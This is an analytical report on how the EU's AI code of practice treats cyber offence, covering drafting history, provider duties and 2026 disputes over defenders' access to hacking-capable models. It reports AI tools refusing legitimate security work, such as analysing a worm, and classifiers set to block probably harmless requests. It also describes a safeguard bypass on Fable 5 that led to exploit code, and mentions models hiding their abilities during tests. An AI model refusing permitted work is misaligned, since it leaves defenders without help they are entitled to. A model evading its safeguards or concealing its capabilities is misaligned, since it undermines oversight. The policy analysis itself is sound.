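# How the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats cyber offence

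## How cyber offence came onto the list, November 2024 to July 2025

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models and names four risks that every company signing it must assess and keep at an acceptable level. One is cyber offence, the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Its inclusion is contentious because defenders need the same skills that such attacks require, above all finding flaws in software.

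### The law behind the code

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers (companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market) when their models carry "systemic risk". Article 55(1) lists these duties, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces it in full. A provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Cyber offence falls under the duty to assess and mitigate. Limiting what a model can do to other people's computers is separate from protecting the model against theft, though both are called cybersecurity.

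The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It uses training computation as a stand-in for capability, and presumes systemic risk once a model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

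Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code, rather than companies or Commission officials. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, chose them using criteria that included having no financial interests. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, led by the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They worked in public rounds, and by the time of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) they had received 427 submissions from an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

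The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that signing the code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that show compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

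The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, so the AI Office may still find that a signatory has failed in its duties. Some commentaries overstate the benefit of signing. Booth and Woolslayer, for example, write in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that signatories "will be presumed to conform" with the Act. Under the Act, a presumption of conformity comes with harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write, and the code's drafters described the code as a bridge until such standards exist. The duties applied from 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market, according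 to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### One skill, two uses

Suppose a security researcher reads through a program that hospitals use to exchange patient files and finds that an oddly worded request makes it hand over any file without a password. She can tell the maker, who writes a correction, called a patch, and sends it to every hospital. Someone else who finds the same flaw can write an exploit, a short piece of code that sends the request automatically, and use it to copy the records of every hospital that has not yet installed the patch. Both did the same work to find the flaw. Even writing an exploit does not show that someone is a criminal, since the maker may well want one to confirm that the flaw is real and that the patch fixes it.

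An AI model that can find software flaws is called dual-use because it can find them for both attackers and defenders, whose requests may look the same. It therefore matters a good deal whether a rule targets the skill or the attacks it makes possible, and the drafters of the code of practice began with the skill.

### Four versions of the entry

Cyber offence came first on the list of systemic risks in all three drafts and third in the final text. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. That draft listed six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, in December, listed five. The third, published on 11 March 2025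 according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed four. The final text kept those four as "specified systemic risks", which no signatory may leave out.

The entry itself changed in every round, and so did the assurances around it.

| Version | What the cyber offence entry covers | Assurance about beneficial uses | Note protecting research |
|---|---|---|---|
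| Draft 1, November 2024 | Offensive capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation" | Many listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses | None |
| Draft 2, December 2024 | Offensive capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks; examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and attack scaling | As before, and a capability does not necessarily mean systemic risk | Under the chemical and biological entry only |
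| Draft 3, March 2025 | As draft 2, with "operational use" added and "for example" struck out | Both points kept, but only as possible material for a recital | None |
| Final text, July 2025 | Enabling such attacks, including by significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing impact | Sentence gone; a recital favours methods that preserve beneficial capabilities | None |

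The first draft's wording stayed close to that of the AI Act. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions offensive cyber capabilities and gives vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use as examples. Taken literally, the draft entry made finding vulnerabilities a systemic risk, no matter who did it or how small the harm. The only qualification came on the next page, under "Dangerous model capabilities", where signatories recognised that many of these capabilities are also important for beneficial uses. The drafters knew that the list was unsettled, and beneath it they printed an open question about how to decide whether a risk is systemic.

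The drafters responded in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A risk now qualified on several grounds, including that major international frameworks recognise it, that a provider can meaningfully assess it at the level of the model, and that somebody has already shown how to test for parts of it. Cyber offence stayed on the list, but only for capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The drafters also removed the word "dangerous" from the heading over the capabilities, and explained in a note on their changes that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This draft goes further than the other three versions in separating capabilities from the harm they could cause.

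The drafters also attached a note to the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stating that it was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications in related domains". Oddly, they attached no such note to the cyber entry directly above it, although security research is at least as clear a case of legitimate work with dangerous knowledge. They gave no reason, and the omission is not good evidence of their intent, because they had warned in the same document that they had been short of time and might not have got round to some passages.

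The third draft made the entry on cyber offence stricter through small changes in wording. The drafters added "operational use" without defining it; presumably it means running an attack on a live target. They also deleted "for example" from the sentence that listed the techniques, so that the entry "includes" them, and a new glossary defined "including" as introducing a minimum. Together, the deletion and the definition made automated vulnerability discovery a fixed part of the risk rather than an example of it.

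Another glossary entry was more favourable to defenders. It defined cyberattacks as "unauthorised" actions against computer infrastructure. Penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own systems, would have fallen outside this definition because it is authorised. The final glossary has no entry for cyberattacks. The loss is probably small, because the term "malicious actors" in the final wording partly serves the same purpose, but a defender could have pointed to the definition.

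In July 2025 Samwald and colleagues rewrote the sentence. The risk now comes from enabling attacks, rather than from "offensive cyber capabilities that could enable" them. Signatories must now consider at least two effects: significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly greater impact in offensive operations. Vulnerability discovery and the other techniques are listed after "e.g. through", as ways those effects might come about. The new phrases match the third draft's entry on chemical and biological weapons almost word for word, so the drafters seem to have used that entry as a template.

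The change has both an advantage and a drawback for defenders. A model no longer meets the description merely by finding flaws, because the description now requires a significant effect for attackers. But it also covers lowering barriers to entry, where defensive and offensive uses are hardest to separate. A model that lets a small hospital's only technician do software checks that once needed a specialist may lower the barrier for an unskilled criminal by the same amount. The entry counts the criminal's gain but does not mention the technician's.

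Most of the assurances did not last. By the third draft, the note on legitimate research had been removed from the chemical and biological entry, so neither that entry nor the cyber entry had one. The third draft kept the sentence that a capability does not necessarily imply systemic risk only as "potential material for future Recital", and no such recital followed. Recital (f) of the final code encourages targeted methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", but its one example is biomedical. The recital also concerns how a company should mitigate a risk, whereas the lost sentence concerned whether there was a risk at all.

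A defender could still build an argument on the remaining text, though it offers less support. Appendix 1 of the final text treats offensive cyber capabilities as a "potential" source of systemic risk, and another recital calls for doubts about that appendix to be resolved in light of the probability and severity of harm. All four versions also list the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of risk. That could have been a natural place to credit a model for helping defenders, but the text explains the term only by the number, capacity and motivation of those who might misuse the model.

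### What critics asked for

The fullest public comment on the cyber entry came from Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts openly shared AI models. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft, criticised the list of risks as a whole. The company thought the drafters had adopted the concerns of a few large developers, favoured remote hazards over likely ones, and neglected the unintended damage that hasty commercial deployment can do. It was less critical of the entries on cyber offence and discrimination, which it found "more grounded in specific models of harm" than the rest. Its only doubt about cyber offence was whether anyone could tie the risk to measurable properties of a model outside a particular setting.

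That doubt is serious, because whether a model's ability to find flaws leads to attacks depends on who has access, what tools surround the model and how quickly owners of vulnerable software patch it. A test of the model alone measures little of this. The drafters partly addressed the problem by telling signatories, in a recital, to take the surrounding system into account, but they kept the model as the unit of assessment.

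Hugging Face also addressed the dual-use problem more directly than the other critics. One of its examples of systemic risk was hackers who use AI to sift terabytes of data for vulnerabilities and leaked secrets. It suggested using the same systems to warn people whose information had leaked, and proposed benchmarks that measure a model's legitimate and adversarial performance side by side to show the trade-off. The final text does not require such paired measurements. In March 2025 the company complained again, in *EU AI Act* (2025), that the third draft enshrined two of the "most problematic" categories of risk. Given the company's earlier ranking, cyber offence is unlikely to have been one of them.

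HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outside researchers to report flaws. According to Booth and Woolslayer, who work there, the company asked the drafters to include bug bounties, red teaming (simulated attacks) and procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities. All three appear in the final text, but they serve to secure AI companies' own models and infrastructure. Booth and Woolslayer do not discuss whether researchers may use a model to look for flaws in other people's software.

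The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, complained about the burden on providers. This objection would be about as strong if cyber offence were not on the list.

In March 2025, while the third draft was under discussion, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, which they had never intended. The drafters had taken discrimination off the main list and put it on a list of risks "for potential consideration", arguing that other laws dealt better with such matters. The final text partly meets the objection, though the letter may not be the reason. Signatories must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for systemic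 risks beyond the four specified ones, which stayed the same. The politicians did not mention cyber offence in their letter.

Of these four submissions, only Hugging Face's dealt with cyber offence, and its complaint was about measurement. None contained a request for a security research exemption like the one biologists briefly had. There were several hundred submissions in all, so somebody else may well have requested one. Still, the conflict between the code and defenders' work was not a prominent theme while the wording could still be changed.

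### Who signed

The Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025), a reporter for Euronews, counted 26 companies. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, and the September 2026 version has 21, with eight small organisations removed and AI Studio Delta added. The large developers have stayed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the cyber offence entry has no practical effect on those without a frontier model.

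Elon Musk's company xAI is listed separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers cyber offence. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that other parts of the Act and the code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

Meta publicly declined to sign, and Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories either, though their absence is weaker evidence of refusal than a public statement. In the second draft, the AI Office had pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same for every provider, signatory or not, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the code, so non-signatories have to work out from the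 AI Act itself whether cyberattacks are among the systemic risks that Article 55 still requires them to assess for models above the threshold.

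## What the July 2025 text requires of a provider

For every model with systemic risk, signatories describe how it could cause harm, test it, estimate the risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office. For example, a hypothetical model called Heron can read the code of server software, find unreported flaws and write working exploits for them. Its provider has signed the code and wants to offer Heron in the EU. At least two weeks before launch, the provider must have a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses risks and when it accepts them.

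### Scenarios, tests and estimates

The provider can't dismiss cyber offence as irrelevant, because it is one of the four specified risks. Under Measure 2.2 it writes risk scenarios describing how the harm might come about, and it chooses how many and how detailed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has four for cyber offence: a self-spreading worm, simultaneous attacks on electrical substations, an automated ransomware campaign and the theft of military and commercial secrets. For Heron, the provider might describe a small ransomware gang of modest skill that uses Heron to find an unknown flaw in a common mail server and locks the files of several hundred hospitals before a patch exists. It need not describe a case in which the mail server's maker uses Heron to find and fix the flaw first.

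The provider then gathers information that doesn't depend on Heron, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. It also tests Heron. Measure 3.2 requires these tests to be at least state of the art and to include open-ended testing. Its examples include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model.

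Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the skill that the attackers in the scenario could apply to getting the most out of the model. If the gang could connect Heron to hacking tools, let it retry a failed exploit for days or retrain it on its own examples, the testers must do the same. They must also guard against the model hiding its abilities during a test. Where appropriate, they work with the version that has the fewest safety mitigations. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must test Heron too, unless the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, or can show that Heron is no riskier than a model it has already assessed.

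The exam-style benchmarks that developers usually publish would be of little help here. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the AI model that best matched their labels out of three tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the whole collection. It classified 31 questions as testing offensive cyber capabilities, 29 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and two from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts.

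The researchers also defined a broader cyber offence category that included tool use, autonomy, power-seeking and lawlessness. It covered 0.8% of the questions. That figure overstates how much they cover cyber offence, because 1,353 of the category's 1,595 questions concern lawlessness, and a model's attitude to the law is poor evidence of whether it can break into a server.

The count of 31 is so low that errors by the AI judge would hardly matter. But none of the six benchmarks was built to test hacking, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, specialised security tests and confidential evaluations. Their conclusion that organisations lack standardised methods for assessing cyber offence therefore goes further than their data. METR lists two public tests made for the purpose, Cybench and CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench measures whether AI agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications.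 The study does show that a provider could not base its assessment of Heron on ordinary exam scores. Specialised tests are limited too, since, as METR warns, benchmark scores have no clear relation to real-world harm.

Under Measure 3.4, the provider uses the scenarios and test results to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a range of damages in euros, or a verbal rating such as "moderate" or "critical". The provider does not subtract benefits from the estimate, but defensive work can still lower the probability of harm. For example, if makers of server software get Heron early and patch their products, the attack on the hospitals becomes less likely.

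The offence-defence balance adds little to that argument. Signatories consider it when they identify risks, but they must identify cyber offence as a risk whatever they conclude about the balance. They may also consider the balance when they estimate the risk, though no measure clearly requires them to.

### Risk tiers without a number

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define risk tiers for cyber offence in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the provider's model has not yet reached. The provider must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For risks outside the four the code specifies, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

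The code sets no numerical threshold for cyber offence, such as a test score, a number of flaws or an amount of damage. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

METR gives an example of a tier but stresses that the code does not prescribe it. A model reaches this tier if it can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost. METR's proposed test is whether the model can solve, at least half the time, offensive challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Because the skill is dual-use, the test cannot show whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

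OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework that the company uses under the code, has three tiers and describes them in words:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** it substantially strengthens small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
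- **Tier 3:** without human intervention, it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model that can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal also qualifies.

Heron would probably be in tier 2, because it automates both finding and exploiting flaws. Whether it belongs in tier 3 depends on how many well-defended systems it can break into and how much help it needs. The public summary gives no test scores that would settle this. OpenAI writes that it sets performance levels in advance as warning signs and then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

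Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and can redraw the tiers when they do. Setting tiers in advance therefore only partly stops providers from adjusting their risk tolerance when a release is near, though CSET argues that it does stop them. Signatories must record how and why they made each change, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A provider that raised a tier just before launching a model would leave written evidence of the change.

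OpenAI had reason to revise its rules in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It was applying its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy that overlaps with the framework it uses under the code. The policy requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capabilities, and during development for one with "Critical" capabilities. Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the code, a signatory whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one, since there must be at least one tier the model has not reached.

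Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that so much discretion for providers could weaken the constraints on AI agents. The effect on defenders depends on the provider. One may set its tiers high and offer Heron to everyone, while another sets them low and restricts access to the same model, and both may be following the code. The AI Office could narrow the difference through guidance. In their accompanying statement, reprinted in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the text, the drafters call for continuing guidance of this kind and for regular updates, for example every two years.

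### The decision to release

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may go on developing, offering or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, taking mitigations into account. Reaching a tier therefore does not by itself bar Heron from the market. If the risk is too high, the provider must withhold or restrict Heron, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. If Heron is already on sale, the provider may have to withdraw it.

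The provider must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, tests that failed to show everything the model can do, and users who get round the mitigations. All three are real possibilities with Heron and are reasons for tighter restrictions.

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that hold up against people who try to defeat them. It lists examples, none of them compulsory. The provider could filter Heron's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, limit access to vetted users, or give other people tools to reduce the risk.

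METR combines several of these in its template. Users must prove their identity before they can use advanced offensive capabilities, and the developer may redirect requests from unverified users to a weaker model. The developer also monitors for criminal use, bans offenders and may report them to the police. Refusals and filters need only be a "best effort" for cyber offence, whereas for chemical and biological weapons METR wants refusals that withstand dedicated attempts to break them. METR does not explain the difference, and it cautions that its mitigations may not be sufficient.

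Commitment 6 requires the provider to protect Heron's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft through measures such as encryption, access controls and checks on staff. This matters for cyber offence because a thief who had the parameters could remove the refusals and run Heron without supervision. Preventing theft is a separate duty from controlling what paying customers may ask Heron to do, and the measures for one do not achieve the other.

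Samwald and colleagues were also more precise about theft than about cyber offence. The provider must defend against attackers including outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

In the Model Report, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the margin it used and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must include all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk when mitigations are in place with the risk when testers bring out everything the model can do, and list the topics on which Heron should refuse instructions.

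The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time Heron goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. No measure requires the provider to wait for the Office's approval before launch. If Heron is among the provider's most capable models, the provider must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

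Outsiders see much less than the regulator because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. A security researcher whose requests Heron refuses may therefore never learn what reasons the provider gave the regulator.

### A second version for security firms

Suppose the provider now makes two versions of Heron. The public version explains flaws and suggests patches but refuses to write exploits. The security version refuses far fewer requests, and the provider offers it only to security firms after checking their identity and purpose, much as several real companies have done with their own models.

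The security version counts in the risk assessment. In that context, the code's glossary defines "model" as all the versions that together make up the risk, expressly including the most advanced versions and their counterparts with "limited or no" mitigations. The provider therefore can't base its case on the public version alone. It has to consider what happens if an employee of a vetted firm sells access or an intruder steals the firm's password. The Model Report must describe both versions and how their mitigations and risks differ. If the provider adds the security version after the launch, and this materially undermines its earlier justification, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before offering that version.

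This gives a cautious provider a reason to vet only a few firms, since each additional firm is another possible source of a leak. But it would make little sense to leave the security version out of the assessment, because that version is the most useful to an attacker. The assessment also counts vetting as a mitigation, so the combined risk may well be acceptable. The arrangement works less well for defenders who are not security firms. A hospital technician who wants to check whether a flaw is exploitable would have only the public version, unless the provider also vets hospitals.

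### Legitimate security work in the text

The code gives defenders some support. Recital (f), on targeted methods, would fit a filter that lets Heron write an exploit for a test server but not for a stranger's live system. The recital's example is biomedical, but nothing in it excludes software. It also states that such precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so a provider short of time could still choose a blunter method.

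The glossary may offer a stronger argument. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and Measure 5.1 requires appropriate mitigations. A refusal that blocks thousands of harmless requests and stops no attack is arguably not necessary. But two other recitals favour the restriction in doubtful cases. One calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and the other invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking.

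Giving tools to other actors is the mitigation that comes closest to treating defence as a way of reducing risk. If the provider built a scanner that let software makers run Heron on their own code, it could list the scanner as a mitigation and argue that every patched flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to exploit.

No measure requires signatories to record how their restrictions hinder legitimate users. The provider must describe the limitations of its safety mitigations in the Model Report, but the one example given concerns safety, namely that training on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to detect later. The provider need not count the penetration testers it refuses or estimate how many flaws went unpatched because of a filter. Complaints may reach it, since the examples of post-market monitoring include collecting user feedback, but that monitoring is meant to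 establish whether the risk is still acceptable. A provider can therefore produce a complete report without mentioning that it refuses too much, although it would have to explain why the risk was acceptable if it refused too little.

### Protection for independent evaluators

Measure 3.5 requires the provider, after the launch, to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of Heron on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. The provider must publish its criteria for selecting them. A model is exempt only if it is no riskier than one already assessed. The provider may not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without their express permission, or retaliate against them legally or technically for testing the model or publishing what they find.

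Evaluators are protected from retaliation only if they do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law, or use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety. They also must not use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the provider can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception could often matter for cyber offence, because a paper on how to get past Heron's refusals might also show attackers how to do it.

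The protection covers only testing of Heron itself. The provider may not retaliate against an evaluator who meets the conditions and shows that Heron's refusals fail under pressure. A researcher who uses Heron to look for flaws in a hospital's software has no such protection. The provider may suspend her account if its filters mistake her for an attacker, and the code gives her no right to get it back.

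## Restricted models and the dispute over defenders' access, August 2025 to September 2026

On 7 April 2026, eight months after the AI Act's duties began to apply, Anthropic, one of the code's signatories, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to everyone. The company judged it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

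Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and provided up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to find the flaws first.

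By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, compared with the about 200 that had them.

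### One model, two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, much like the hypothetical Heron. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, was for participants in Project Glasswing. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests to Fable 5 and its answers. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

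Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it is much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. The classifiers also block ambiguous requests, and the company gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example. A hospital technician who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in her own server software may therefore get a response from Opus 4.8 instead, even if her purpose is honest.

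OpenAI varies the refusals according to who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, illustrates the three levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit, for instance to check that a patch holds. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a test server to run it on, but will not try the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group after stricter checks, will also try it on a live target. OpenAI intended this version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

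### How Europe got access

On 11 May OpenAI offered the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). It also offered the cyber model to vetted European companies, governments and cybersecurity authorities. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage" (Quartz, 2026). IAPP reported that Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because the invitation came at short notice. That month 30 members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA.

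Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quoted an ENISA source who said that access was still unconfirmed. The two sides were discussing how to make it secure on the European side. Some outlets wrongly took the offer to mean that the agency already had the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), for example, cited a Financial Times report that ENISA had received access.

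On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the order did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access partly because of that practical problem, but the order itself excluded Europeans.

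The order came after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including much weaker ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

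In late June, the US government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and it lifted the controls on 30 June. European users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after almost three weeks without it, but not to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to approved American organisations and was still coordinating with the US government over its foreign partners.

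On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then the agency also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasted ENISA's access to Astra within a week of its release with the five months since Anthropic announced Mythos. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has never offered Mythos to the general public. OpenAI also had an existing arrangement to build on, since ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

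The export controls were in force for only 18 of the 156 days between the announcement of Mythos and ENISA's access. Anthropic first offered access almost eight weeks after the announcement, and ENISA waited another ten weeks after the controls ended. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to both the US order and months of negotiation over the nature and scope of the access. The US government probably still influenced the process after the order ended, because Anthropic was still consulting it about foreign partners, but it is unclear how much of the last ten weeks this explains. ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

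### The complaints and the replies

The most direct complaint is that models refuse legitimate work. The writer of AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, asked Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to help analyse a worm that was stealing passwords and keys from programmers. The worm targeted Claude Code itself. The tool refused, citing Anthropic's usage policy, and linked to an application form for security professionals. This is one person's account, but it shows why filtering is hard, since an explanation of how the worm steals credentials could also help somebody write another one.

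That form is part of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's remedy, which lets approved professionals do legitimate dual-use work with fewer blocks. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares such vetting to banks' checks on new customers. US law made banks liable for what criminals did with their accounts, and deliberate ignorance was no defence. Helton suspects that AI companies may face similar liability, which would give them a reason to check users even if no regulator required it.

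Vetting also burdens applicants. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic required them to let it retain their data, so a firm that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing needed a separate workspace. Data retention is awkward for a penetration tester who has promised clients confidentiality. Vetting can also take a long time, as it did for ENISA, a public agency backed by the Commission, although few applicants have to negotiate terms like ENISA's.

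Others object to who gets access. Independent developer Simon Willison called the restriction of Mythos Preview bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners", though he also thought the danger might warrant a huge effort to get ahead of it. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CEPS doubted that early access would help enough people, pointing out that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were already large enough to be included.

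This objection was strongest in April and has weakened since. In August, Anthropic widened access through security vendors' products and set up a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, introduced on 6 October, that include Mythos models. A small firm on a paid plan can now apply, which it could not do when Anthropic picked the partners itself. The firm still has to know that the programme exists and persuade Anthropic that its work qualifies.

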